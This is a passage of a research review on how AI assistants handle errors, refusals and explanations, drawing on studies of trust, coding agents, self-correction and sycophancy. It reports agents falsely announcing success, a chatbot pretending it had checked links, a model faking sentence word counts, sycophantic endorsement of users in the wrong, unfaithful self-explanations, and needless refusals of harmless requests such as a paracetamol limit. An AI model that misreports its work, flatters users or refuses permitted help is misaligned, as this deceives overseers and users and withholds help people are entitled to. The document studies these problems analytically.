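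Unlike Sen and Lee's experiment, this one compares an adviser who corrected their own mistake with one who made none. The adviser who found the mistake in the rule book and corrected it without outside help still scored nearly two points lower. On a separate trust scale from 1 to 100, that adviser scored 64, compared with 85 for the one who made no mistake. Self-correction therefore doesn't always restore full trust, at least when the adviser is a human expert.

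It also didn't protect the adviser better than correction by the AI. If anything, the adviser lost least when the AI stepped in automatically, the opposite of what Sen and Lee's results suggest. But the differences between the three ways of working were not statistically reliable, and each group had fewer than 30 people. The adviser also accepted the AI's corrections, whereas Drew never responded to Dr. Kerry's. People may also see an expert as careful for using a safety check, but see a chatbot as simply wrong when another chatbot has to correct it.

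### What it takes for a user to correct an assistant

In the experiments so far, participants only watched as somebody else found the error, but real users often have to find it themselves. In a master's thesis at Radboud University in the Netherlands, *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, Erdal (2025) examined what users do after they find an error. Erdal searched a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 for cases in which a user kept objecting to an error over several messages, found 24, and analysed six of them turn by turn.

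The simplest correction took one message. A user had asked about the asteroid Perdix, and ChatGPT gave the wrong catalogue number. The user replied, "isn't it 8758 not 11195?", phrasing the right answer as a question, as people often do when they correct each other politely. ChatGPT agreed at once. The user then sent four more messages to find out why it had made the mistake, and whether it had "hallucinated", before asking for a new overview of the asteroid with the right number in the request.

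In another conversation, a user asked ChatGPT for a paragraph on the Canadian court case of Nancy B., a patient who won the right to have her life support withdrawn. ChatGPT described a different dispute. When the user wrote that the case was about the right to withdraw care, ChatGPT apologised, then invented a husband who wanted to remove a feeding tube from his unconscious wife. The user replied that Nancy B. had made the choice herself. ChatGPT answered "You are correct", then described her as in a coma and unable to decide.

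For the third attempt, the user pasted in about 175 words from a published account of the case. ChatGPT paraphrased them correctly, but by then the user had done the research that ChatGPT was supposed to do. The next paragraph again described a family disagreement that the pasted text had ruled out, and the user asked for a version without the family. Erdal borrows the phrase "repair without understanding" from the researchers Pütz and Esposito to describe replies like the second one, which seem to accept a correction but miss its content.

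Giving less information worked even worse. A user who had quoted lines from a hymn told ChatGPT only that its title was wrong, and twice got another wrong title. When the user finally gave the right one, "Babylon is Fallen", ChatGPT rejected it. Flagging an error helps only if the assistant can work out or look up the right answer. Otherwise it guesses again, and the user has to check the new answer too.

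Some users eventually stopped trying to fix the problem. One asked for a link to a laptop's support page and received three that didn't work. When the user complained, "I have to find it myself", ChatGPT replied that the link might have changed "since I last checked", although it had never checked any link. Erdal calls this "performative accountability". The reply looks like the explanation a person would be expected to give in the same position, but the model has no record of why it produced the earlier answer.

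Erdal searched for repeated objections and repeated apologies, so the thesis can't show how often corrections fail. The models are also more than two years old, and newer assistants can often look up a court case or test a link. The conversations are still useful because they show problems that a trust rating misses. The user who asked about Nancy B. ended up with a usable paragraph, thanked ChatGPT and might well have given it a good score.

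### Can assistants find their own errors?

An assistant can spare users this work only if it notices the error first. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tested whether language models fix a mistake as readily in their own words as in someone else's. The researchers planted identical errors in the user's message and in text presented as the model's own. The 14 models, none of which had a separate reasoning stage, often corrected the error in the user's message but not in their own answer, a "blind spot" the researchers put at 64.5%.

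That figure comes from planted errors, so it doesn't estimate how often assistants miss mistakes in ordinary use. Of the errors the models made themselves, they demonstrably knew enough to catch at least 4% to 11%. Including examples of error correction in training reduced the blind spot. The finding suggests that users of such a model could uncover more mistakes by pasting an answer back as their own draft than by asking the assistant whether it is sure.

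A correction can also pass unnoticed. *When to Intervene?* (2026), a study of AI agents on multi-step tasks, records separately whether an agent recovers from an error and whether it visibly recognises the error. Agents recover from some errors just by carrying on with the task. A user who sees only the finished result has no reason to credit the agent for this.

### Correcting code together

Programming offers the best evidence on users and assistants correcting work together, because coding agents, which edit files and run commands at a developer's request, leave detailed records. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. The developers corrected the agent's work, rejected it or reported a failure in 45.7% of turns, and interrupted the agent in another 4.5%. The agents seldom stopped to ask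 a question.

Work could succeed despite frequent objections. A language model rated 87.5% of the sessions at least 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. Much of the correcting was ordinary collaboration, in which a developer with a clear goal kept adjusting the details. But only 59.4% of the code agents wrote ended up in the developers' saved versions of their projects.

Baumann and colleagues also compared sessions by who wrote the saved code. In "vibe coding", the agent wrote nearly all of it. The costs in the table are for running the agent.

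| Who wrote the saved code | Agent's code that survived | Typical cost per 100 saved lines | Typical time per 100 saved lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer and agent | 55.9% | $0.92 | 5.5 minutes |
| Agent (vibe coding) | 65.0% | $2.71 | 10.7 minutes |
| Developer, with the agent helping in other ways | – | $1.33 | 7.6 minutes |

Developers who wrote code together with the agent threw away more of the agent's code, but their sessions were cheaper and faster for each line they kept. Vibe coding also introduced about 3.2 times as many security weaknesses per line as this shared work. When developers keep most of an agent's code, it may therefore mean that they are checking it less, a possibility that Baumann and colleagues also raise.

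These comparisons don't prove that working together causes better results, because developers may give the agent different kinds of tasks to do alone than they work on with it. The cost figures also make collaboration look cheaper than it is, because they divide the agent's cost by all the saved lines, including those the developer typed, and leave out the cost of the developer's time.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used GPT-5.4 to search 20,574 coding sessions, some from an earlier release of the same dataset. They found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. Nine in ten of these took extra effort from the developer or reduced their trust, but did no irreversible damage. Only 9.3% of episodes had a resolution visible in the logs, and in 91.5% of those the developer had to correct the agent explicitly.

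Both percentages are easy to misread. Developers often fix a problem in their own editor or move on without comment, so many of the other episodes may also have ended well. The researchers counted a breakdown only if the developer objected, which excluded every error that an agent caught before anyone complained. The 91.5% therefore shows that agents rarely put things right without explicit correction once a developer is unhappy with their work, but it doesn't measure how often they correct themselves in general.

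The episodes also show why users have to find some errors. In 27%, the agent had misread what the developer wanted. For example, a developer asked for a long list to be split into pages, meaning linked pages, and the agent built a list that kept loading as the reader scrolled. The code could have passed every test, and only the developer knew it was wrong. In another 23% (the categories overlap), the agent misreported its own work, for instance by announcing success too early. Such reports make errors harder for users to find, because they remove the signal that something needs checking. Tang, Chen and colleagues found that breakdowns became less common over time but false reports made up a growing share of them.

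A second agent can take over some of the checking. *Wink* (2026) describes a system, tested in a company with thousands of developers, that monitors a coding agent and intervenes when it strays from its instructions. In one case, a developer had told the coding agent to use a particular review tool, but it began reading the code itself. The second agent detected this and sent it back to the tool, and the coding agent finished the job without the developer having to find the error or argue about it. However, the second agent can only compare the work with the instructions it has, so it would have struggled with the list that the developer hadn't fully described.

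In such cases, developers would like the agent to ask. In a survey for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57% said they watch an agent's output and step in when necessary. They wanted agents to pause at points where they had seen agents make mistakes before. Among those who had stepped in because an agent misunderstood the task, 66% wanted it to check with them when instructions were ambiguous, a larger share than among other developers. Developers can answer a question such as "Separate pages, or one list that keeps loading?" in a few seconds, before the agent writes any wrong code.

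## When do explanations and corrections mislead people?

An explanation or a correction can make an answer look more reliable, whether or not it is, and so discourage people from checking it, as a coding agent's false report of success can. The explanation may be empty or untrue, the correction may replace a right answer with a wrong one, or the assistant may simply be telling users what they want to hear. In each case, people may trust the assistant more without getting better at judging when it is right. People's approval is a poor way to detect this, since they rated hallucinations above refusals and liked partial answers that hid their gaps.

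### Empty reasons

The best-known evidence that any reason will persuade people comes from a study at a university library in New York. For *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), experimenters approached 120 people who were about to use a copying machine and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

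| Reason given | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| Empty | 93% | 24% |
| Real | 94% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for small favours and had no effect on large ones. Langer and colleagues concluded that people follow a script, agreeing to a favour when they are given a reason, until agreeing takes some effort. Then they start to consider the content of the reason.

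People who cite the study often mention only the small favours. *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, points out that those groups had only 15 or 16 people each. For small and large favours combined, the empty reason raised agreement from 37.5% to 50%, which could easily be chance. The post also describes three copying-machine studies by Folkes (1985), which used somewhat different wordings and did not reproduce the result. In the first, people agreed less often when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick", so they were evidently paying attention to the reason given.

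If Langer's account is right, how users react to a refusal should also depend on what they have at stake. The dog owner would probably notice that "I can't help because I'm unable to assist with this request" gives no reason, while someone who had asked out of curiosity might accept it.

In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested whether empty explanations affect trust in software. They asked 30 people to plan meals for an imaginary mother with a mock-up of a nutrition app. Ten people got no explanations, ten got real ones about calories and nutritional values, and ten got empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." Only two of the people who got no explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine who got empty ones and all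 ten who got real ones.

The app recommended a salad for lunch, although the mother disliked salad. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, but four people in each of the other groups did. The "empty" explanation of the meals included a promise that the recommended one would give the best result, and the four who chose the salad after seeing it said they wanted the best result for the mother. The promise, rather than the empty wording, may have changed their decision. The groups were also tiny, and everyone in them had a background in IT.

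Bad explanations can also make people trust a system too little. In an image-classification experiment reported in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019), participants underestimated the system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. A fluent but empty explanation may be harder to notice than an obviously poor one.

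Many assistants now show several steps of reasoning along with an answer. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave 68 people answers to six factual questions, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast. They put a flaw in the reasoning for half of the answers. The flawed reasoning about Miami placed the city in California but still reached the correct answer, that it isn't on the West Coast. Some of the reasoning ended with a confident sentence ("I feel very certain about how I think about this question"), some with a hesitant one, and some with neither.

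In Sun and colleagues' study, participants accepted 94% of the answers that came with sound reasoning and 86% of those with flawed reasoning. An added sentence expressing confidence or hesitation made at least as much difference. Participants accepted 96% of answers with the confident sentence, 91% with neither sentence and 84% with the hesitant one. The researchers had paired the sentences with sound and flawed reasoning equally often, so the confidence expressed didn't indicate whether the reasoning was sound. Many participants said they read the reasoning to check the answer, and some probably did, but one sentence about certainty still swayed them. The study had no group that saw answers without reasoning, so it doesn't show whether displaying reasoning raises trust.

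### Untrue reasons

A reason can be specific and plausible but still false. When the assistant says it made its mistake about 1900 because it forgot an exception, that may be the real cause or just a plausible story. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the answer.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this through prediction. Suppose a model says that a patient has heart disease and that age was the deciding factor. If that is true, reading the explanation should help someone predict what the model will say about a similar but younger patient. The researchers collected explanations from 18 models and had five models predict the answers to 7,000 related cases, with and without the explanation.

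The explanations raised the predictors' accuracy for every model, by 4 to 11 percentage points, which was 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. (If an explanation raises a predictor's accuracy from 70% to 79%, the predictor has gained 9 of a possible 30 points, or 30%.) A model's own explanation also helped more than one written by a different model that had given the same answer, so a model does seem to have some information about itself that an outsider lacks.

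But between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should go straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women. Anyone who had seen only the first answer would have believed that GPT-5.2 was following the principle it cited.

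Explanations of mistakes may be worse than average. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) found that models deciding whether two records describe the same thing sometimes gave less faithful explanations when their answers were wrong. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models which change to a text would reverse their decision. Larger models were better at this. One style of prompt made the explanations look more like a person's reasoning but also made them less faithful.

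A model can also describe its faults well without having better judgement. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three handwritten exam answers about happiness and asked them to match each to its writer, aged 17, 28 or 45. The youngest had written the most formal answer, which most of the models tended to attribute to an adult. After learning who wrote each answer, DeepSeek V4 mentioned its own stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations. When it saw the answers without context, it had been the least accurate of the six models (23%, where guessing would give 33%) and the most confident (88% on average). Three short texts can't establish how common this is, and Lee counted mentions of stereotypes by searching for the word.

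None of these studies tested the reasons assistants give for refusing. The closest evidence comes from *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025), which found that in four open models, the reasoning written before the reply influenced whether the model refused. A user who could read that reasoning would have better evidence about the refusal than one who saw only the reason in the final reply. In 2% of the cases Li and colleagues collected, a safety filter rather than the assistant had blocked the request, so a user who asked the assistant why might get only a guess.

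People don't reliably notice when a reason is untrue. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites a study by Sharma and colleagues in which people who saw unfaithful explanations on their own found them as trustworthy as genuine ones.

An AI's false claims can be more persuasive when it gives false reasons for them. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 1,192 Americans rated how true headlines or trivia statements were on a five-point scale, saw an AI's verdict, and could then change their rating. When the AI called a false headline true, belief in it rose by 0.71 points, and a made-up explanation added another 0.32. When it called a true headline false, belief fell by 1.72 points, and an explanation lowered it by another 0.72. Explanations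 for false headlines misled people less when the conclusion didn't follow from them. People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were no less susceptible than others.

The researchers had checked every statement and explanation themselves, but one of the examples they print treats the claim that an aircraft's black box is black as true and the correct explanation, that it is bright orange, as deceptive. This mistake doesn't affect the figures above, which come from news headlines.

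### Training models to confess

Developers have tried training models directly to give more truthful accounts. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that, when prompted by a system message, follows its answer with a report called a confession. In it, the model lists the instructions it should have followed, judges whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts. During training, a separate grader scores the confession only for honesty, and nothing in it affects the reward for the main answer. Willison (2026) reprinted an explanation by four OpenAI researchers, who compare the arrangement to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in, collect a reward and keep whatever it gained from misbehaving.

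In OpenAI's example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model could not easily guarantee these lengths, so it wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, even though the first had 11 words. In its confession, the model reported that it had not met the requirement.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, OpenAI reports a 4.4% chance that the model broke an instruction and then didn't confess. As worded, that is a share of all the tests, so it doesn't mean that the model confessed to 95.6% of its failures. In 1,000 tests, there would be 44 unconfessed failures. The model would have confessed to 91% of its failures if it had failed 500 of those tests, but only 56% if it had failed 100.

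OpenAI says that when the model failed to confess, it was almost always because it was confused, for example because it didn't realise it had made a mistake. Confessions are therefore better at exposing a shortcut like the false word counts than an honest error like the one about 1900. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and presents it as a way to monitor models, not to prevent bad behaviour.

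*Split Personality Training* (2026) describes earlier work closer to the student's case. Researchers trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions and found that the models then also admitted to hidden aims. The paper's own method trains an add-on to report honestly. The add-on is off while the model writes its main answer, so training it can't change that answer.

Models can also confess to things they haven't done. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked models about traits they hadn't been trained to have, such as inventing citations or promoting themselves. Llama-3.3-70B admitted to four such traits on 17.5% to 20% of the questions, while two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. Some of these admissions may have been true, since most language models sometimes invent citations. But when a user presses an assistant to admit a fault, it may give the answer the question seems to call for.

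### Corrections that spoil right answers

Suppose the student next asks whether 2000 was a leap year, and the assistant correctly says yes. The student remembers the rule about century years and asks, "Are you sure?" If the assistant apologises and changes its answer to no, it sounds just as honest as it did when it corrected itself about 1900.

In *On the Intersection of Self-Correction and Trust in Language Models*, Krishna (2023) recorded GPT-3.5 correctly answering that Canada is not part of the United Kingdom. When asked to check its facts and keep the answer if it found no errors, it apologised and chose the option saying Canada was. At the next check it apologised again and went back to the right answer, and at the one after that it apologised and picked a different wrong one. The apologies were almost identical, so a user couldn't have told the good correction from the bad ones. In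 the same year, Laban and colleagues challenged several models with questions such as "Are you sure?" in their "FlipFlop" experiment and found that the models' answers became less accurate on average.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, had 29 open-weight models (models anyone can download) reconsider their answers without new information. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on 1,319 school mathematics problems rose by 25.5 percentage points, even though it changed 19.1% of its initially correct answers to wrong ones, because it corrected more answers than it spoiled.

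| | Right after the second try | Wrong after the second try | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 186 | 44 | 230 |
| Wrong at first | 381 | 708 | 1,089 |
| Total | 567 | 752 | 1,319 |

The model changed 44 of its 230 right answers to wrong ones (19.1%) and corrected 381 of its 1,089 wrong answers (35%). The net gain was 337 right answers, or 25.5% of all the problems. The gain was large because so few of the model's answers were right to begin with.

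A better model would have more right answers to spoil. Suppose it got 900 out of 1,000 problems right at first, then spoiled and repaired answers at those same rates. It would repair 35 of its 100 wrong answers and spoil 172 of its 900 right ones, so its score would fall from 90% to about 76%. At these rates, a second try helps only a model that starts below about 65%.

Llama's first score of 17% is also oddly low, since this model normally solves most such problems when it can write out its working. Some of the 381 repairs may therefore reflect how the test was run. Zhang warns that answer formats and length limits affected the results.

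On a test of yes-or-no questions about a passage, the second try made results worse in 20 of 28 cases. Zhang also compared five ways of asking 11 models to reconsider on this test. All five lowered accuracy on average. A neutral request to double-check lowered it the least, while pushing a model to change its answer ruined more right answers than it corrected wrong ones. A sceptical user may have the same effect without meaning to. Zhang tested no leading commercial models, so these rates don't show how often the assistants most people use would change their answers under pressure.

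### Assistants that agree with the user

Giving way to a user's mistaken doubt is a form of sycophancy, agreeing with or yielding to users at the expense of accuracy. Sycophancy is harder to spot in personal advice, where there may be no correct answer to check against. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied how often models endorse users' actions and how this affects users.

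The researchers first tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit community where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged that all of these posters were in the wrong, but in 51% of cases the models told the poster they were not. On general requests for advice, the models endorsed the asker's actions far more often than people, who did so 39% of the time.

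The researchers then ran two experiments. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in one of these conflicts and read a reply that either supported them or agreed with the community. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored on seven-point scales when the replies were sycophantic.

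| | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.45 | −0.49 |

People rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality in both experiments. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. They were reluctant to make amends, possibly because the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person less often.

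Neither experiment had a group that received no advice, so part of the difference may come from the other chatbot talking people out of their position. In the second experiment, nobody could know whether a participant was in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues also asked only what people intended to do and didn't follow up on what they did. The effect on trust is easier to interpret. It is awkward for developers because training on users' ratings would reward the replies that made people less willing to put things right.

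Users can't find out whether an assistant is sycophantic by asking it. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models how they would behave in various situations, then compared their answers with what the models did. The answers were almost useless as predictions, with an average correlation of 0.04 (where 1 would be perfect). The models denied being sycophantic nearly every time. Their predictions were somewhat better (0.16) when the question was about AI assistants in general.

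### What helps people judge an answer

Telling users when an answer is doubtful can help. In an early experiment on medical questions, Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) found that a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to agree with the system and made their own answers more accurate. Less personal wording, such as "It's not clear, but...", had a weaker effect, which could have been due to chance.

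In Sun's experiment, by contrast, hesitant sentences probably led people to reject more right answers, because the answers seem to have been correct even where the reasoning was flawed. Expressions of doubt are useful only if they appear more often with wrong answers than with right ones, and current models can't be relied on for that. In Lee's test, five of the six models stated confidence that was either unrelated to whether they were right or higher when they were wrong. Claude Fable 5 was the best model in the version without context, where it was right 94% of the time, but its average stated confidence was 67%, so anyone choosing a model by stated confidence would have picked DeepSeek instead.

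Another approach is to give people the case against an answer as well as the case for it. Palod and colleagues showed 125 people with a high-school education eight problems in mathematics, physics or chemistry from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The AI got half of the problems wrong, and participants earned 25 cents each time they judged an answer correctly. The last column of the table shows the measure of calibrated trust from the Rajasthan study.

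| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 6 |
| Arguments for the answer | 74% | 58% | 16 |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66% | 51% | 15 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% | 21 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, and that the other explanations merely persuaded them, but their figures don't support such a sharp contrast. Every kind of explanation widened the gap between how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones. The full reasoning widened it as much as the arguments for and against did, without making people accept more wrong answers. People who saw the arguments for and against accepted the fewest wrong answers,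 but their rate was seven points lower than that of the group that saw no explanation, and this difference could be chance because each percentage is based on about 100 judgements.

The helpfulness ratings are more worrying. People found the one-sided arguments helpful in 83% of cases, more than any other kind of explanation, but also accepted wrong answers most often when they saw them. A developer who chose explanations by these ratings would have picked the one-sided arguments. When people found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time but judged correctly whether it was right only 56% of the time, compared with 67% when they didn't find the reasoning helpful.

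Palod and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when those answers came with sources or contained visible inconsistencies, both of which gave them something to check. But in work by Bo and colleagues, which Palod and colleagues also cite, several interventions reduced over-reliance without making reliance more appropriate overall.

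The student who asked about 2000 can easily test the rule. An assistant that says "2000 was a leap year because it is divisible by 400" gives the student a calculation to check, unlike one that only says "I'm very certain."

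## How should an assistant talk about its refusals and errors?

An assistant can give the student a calculation to check in one sentence. An assistant that refuses a request or corrects itself has to word several such sentences well, and decide when to ask a question first and when to change its mind. Experiments support some of the steps below, but others rest on interviews or on argument alone.

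### Design advice from 2019

*Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) condenses 168 recommendations from research, journalism and industry into 18 guidelines. Under these guidelines, a system should make it easy for users to edit, refine or recover when it is wrong (guideline 9), ask or do less when it is unsure what the user wants (guideline 10), and explain why it did what it did (guideline 11).

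To test the guidelines, 49 design practitioners looked for cases where 20 popular products followed or broke them. The guidelines made sense to the practitioners and applied to many products. The test did not measure whether users did better with products that followed the guidelines. None of the 18 guidelines specifically covers a system that refuses a request it could carry out.

*Resilient Chatbots* (Ashktorab, Jain and colleagues, 2019) compared eight ways a chatbot could respond when it misunderstood a request. In one script, a bank customer wants to add a daughter to a credit card, but the chatbot thinks the customer wants to add a new card. The chatbot could answer the wrong question without comment, ask the customer to try again, ask whether its guess was right, offer a list of likely requests, or pass the customer to a person. It could also use one of three methods to show which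 words it had relied on or hadn't understood.

In 1,624 choices between pairs of scripts, 203 people preferred the list of options to every other reply. Showing the words the chatbot hadn't understood came second. People liked both replies because they offered something to act on, and several valued the "none of the above" option as a way out. Some found it rude when the chatbot carried on with the wrong task. Transferring the customer to a person ranked last in scripts where the customer's second attempt worked, but second in scripts where it failed.

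*Conversational repair strategies to cope with errors and breakdowns in customer service* (2023) reports an experiment with 150 people. Trust in the chatbot was highest after a handover to a person, lower after a list of options, and lowest after the chatbot repeated the question. The participants had no real problem to solve, and a real list may not include what the customer wants. Still, the wish for a response they could act on fits what people later said about refusals by language models.

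Tests with real customers are much rarer. In a randomised field experiment at a large insurance company, having the chatbot and customer work together to clear up misunderstandings resolved more of them.

### Steps for a refusal

The table shows how six steps apply to the dog owner who asked for an antihistamine dose, assuming that the developer does forbid giving doses for animals, and for the reason given.

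| Step | Example | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Ask what the user means, if the answer would change the reply | "Has your dog already eaten some, or do you want to give it some?" | Interviews and simulated conversations |
| Say what the assistant is withholding | "I don't give doses for animals..." | Argument |
| Give the true reason, briefly | "...because I can't check your dog's health or what else is in the tablets." | Experiments for giving a reason, argument for its being true |
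| Say whose rule it is | "That's my developer's rule." | Argument, with some backing from interviews |
| Offer what the assistant can do | "A vet can give you a dose by phone. I can list what they'll ask you." | Experiments |
| Allow a challenge, and say what would count | "If a vet has already told you the dose per kilogram, I can work out the amount for 12 kg." | Experiments on loans and hiring, not on chatbots |

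Tang and colleagues interviewed mental health professionals and users, who wanted assistants to ask questions before refusing. Models seldom ask, even when they recognise that a question is ambiguous, according to *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026).

*Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a user's explanation can help. The researchers started with 398 requests that looked harmful but had a harmless purpose. In one, a social media marketing student asks how to impersonate a celebrity online. A language model played the user in 5,970 conversations with 14 assistants, and they checked each reply against a list of about 18 harmless pieces of information the user needed.

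| | Share of the needed information, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| First reply, purpose unknown | 11–38% |
| One reply, purpose stated at the start | 25–72% |
| Whole conversation, user never explains the purpose | 15–50% |
| Whole conversation, user explains the purpose | 37–75% |

A conversation usually yields more information than a single reply because it contains several replies, so the fair comparison is between the last two rows. Replies to users who stated a purpose contained 16 points more of the needed information than the model's average reply, while replies to users who only objected or rephrased contained 7 points less.

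Zheng, Morgan and colleagues go too far when they conclude that models penalise frustrated users for pushing back. A below-average reply can still add information, and conversations in which users explained nothing did end with more information than they began with. But users who have just been refused often don't know that an explanation would help more than an objection, and the assistant can let them know by asking a question.

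Questions also have a downside. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people asked an assistant for help with everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or a smart lock. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. Everyone then saw three plans, two of which broke a requirement stated in the task.

| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
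| Average time spent reading a plan | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct plan unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a plan with a mistake unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Gap between correct and mistaken plans | 22 points | 24 points |

People who had answered questions were more satisfied and accepted more plans, both good and bad, so they were hardly any better at telling the two apart. It was reasonable for them to accept some of these extra plans, which matched preferences they had just stated and left them less to change. But they also accepted 60% of plans with a mistake in a part the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when the mistake was elsewhere. For example, a person who had chosen to fit a smart lock without help got a plan that included this choice but scheduled the lock's delivery a week too late.

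Asking people about something apparently made them less likely to check it. An assistant that asks the dog owner a question should therefore state afterwards what its answer assumes, such as the dog's weight. No experiment has yet tested whether this makes people more likely to check, and the questions studied came before recommendations, not refusals.

The argument that an assistant should say what it has left out is based on honesty and developers' own rules, not on experiments. The argument for giving a true reason is similar. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), which discusses AI in government agencies, argues that an explanation should give the actual reasons for a decision and not a later justification meant to discourage appeals.

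European law offers a model for telling users whose rule is behind a refusal. According to *Record Sufficiency* (2026), Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a hosting service that restricts someone's content to tell them the facts it relied on, whether it used automated means, which law or contract term applies and why, and how to seek redress. Article 17 covers posts and accounts, and a notice that long would be far too much after every refused chat message. But an assistant could name the rule in a few words and put the other details behind a "Why?" button.

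Users need a way to challenge an assistant's decision. The appeal experiments described earlier concerned loans, jobs and social media posts, and there seem to be no published experiments on appeals within a chat. In Deng and colleagues' simulated conversations, users escalated or left when the assistant repeated a refusal word for word. If the dog owner objects and the assistant still won't give a dose, its second reply should at least respond to the objection.

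### Steps for an error

The next table applies five steps to the student's question about 1900.

| Step | Example | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Name the error | "I said 1900 was a leap year. That was wrong." | Experiments with robots and one chatbot |
| Correct it | "It had 365 days." | Experiment |
| Say what it affects | "If you've counted days across February 1900, your total is one too high." | Argument |
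| Show the check | "Century years must divide by 400, and 1900 ÷ 400 is 4.75." | Experiments, in part |
| Say what remains uncertain | "This is for the modern calendar. Russia still used the older one and did have a 29 February that year." | Experiments, with mixed results |

*Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (2026) describes a very small model that begins a reply at once while a larger model prepares the rest. If the opening is wrong, the larger model by default writes one sentence starting with "Correction:" before it continues. The designers also built one version that moves to the right answer with a short bridging sentence and another that jokes about the mistake. Either might read more smoothly, but a user skimming the reply could miss that the answer has changed.

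There is no direct evidence that an assistant helps users by saying what its error affects, but there is a practical case for it. A student may have already used the wrong answer in their homework, which would then need correcting too. After a coding error, saying what is affected might matter more than apologizing.

Users should be able to check an assistant's answers quickly. One participant in *JudgmentLens* (2026), a study of people reading legal judgments, found a chatbot's answers laborious to verify because the chatbot didn't show where in the document each statement came from. Page numbers would have helped this participant more than a paragraph of reasoning.

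Users can also make it easier for an assistant to correct its errors. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) distinguishes feedback that gives the right answer, feedback that only names the problem, and a bare "wrong". In one test with planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash dealt with 91% of them with feedback and 82% without. An assistant told only "wrong" could ask which part is wrong before guessing again, which would have helped the user with the hymn title.

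*Deep Interaction* (2026) describes a prototype that lets users correct the model's answer without a conversation. They edit the answer directly, as in a document with tracked changes, and the model writes a new one that takes the edits into account, so they don't have to describe where the error is. This suits people who know the right answer but does little for those who only suspect an error.

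### When the refusal is the mistake

In an invented exchange, a man with flu asks an assistant, "How much paracetamol can I take in a day?" It replies, "I can't help with questions about doses." He objects that he is trying not to take too much. He has already had two sachets of a cold remedy that contains paracetamol, and he has thrown away the tablet packet, which had the limit printed on it.

His message gives the assistant a harmless purpose, a reason why refusing could hurt him, and a fact it can check, that the limit appears on ordinary packets. This fact matters most because the assistant then doesn't have to decide whether he is telling the truth. The limit is public and exists to prevent overdoses, so giving it to him does no harm even if his story is false. The assistant should reverse its decision and treat the refusal as an error.

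| Step | What the assistant writes |
|---|---|
| Name the error | "Sorry, I should have answered that. The limit is on every packet, and it helps people avoid taking too much." |
| Correct it | "In Britain, the usual limit for adults is 4,000 mg in 24 hours. That's eight 500 mg tablets, no more than two at a time and at least four hours apart." |
| Say what it affects | "Your sachets count towards the limit, and so do any tablets you've taken since you asked me." |
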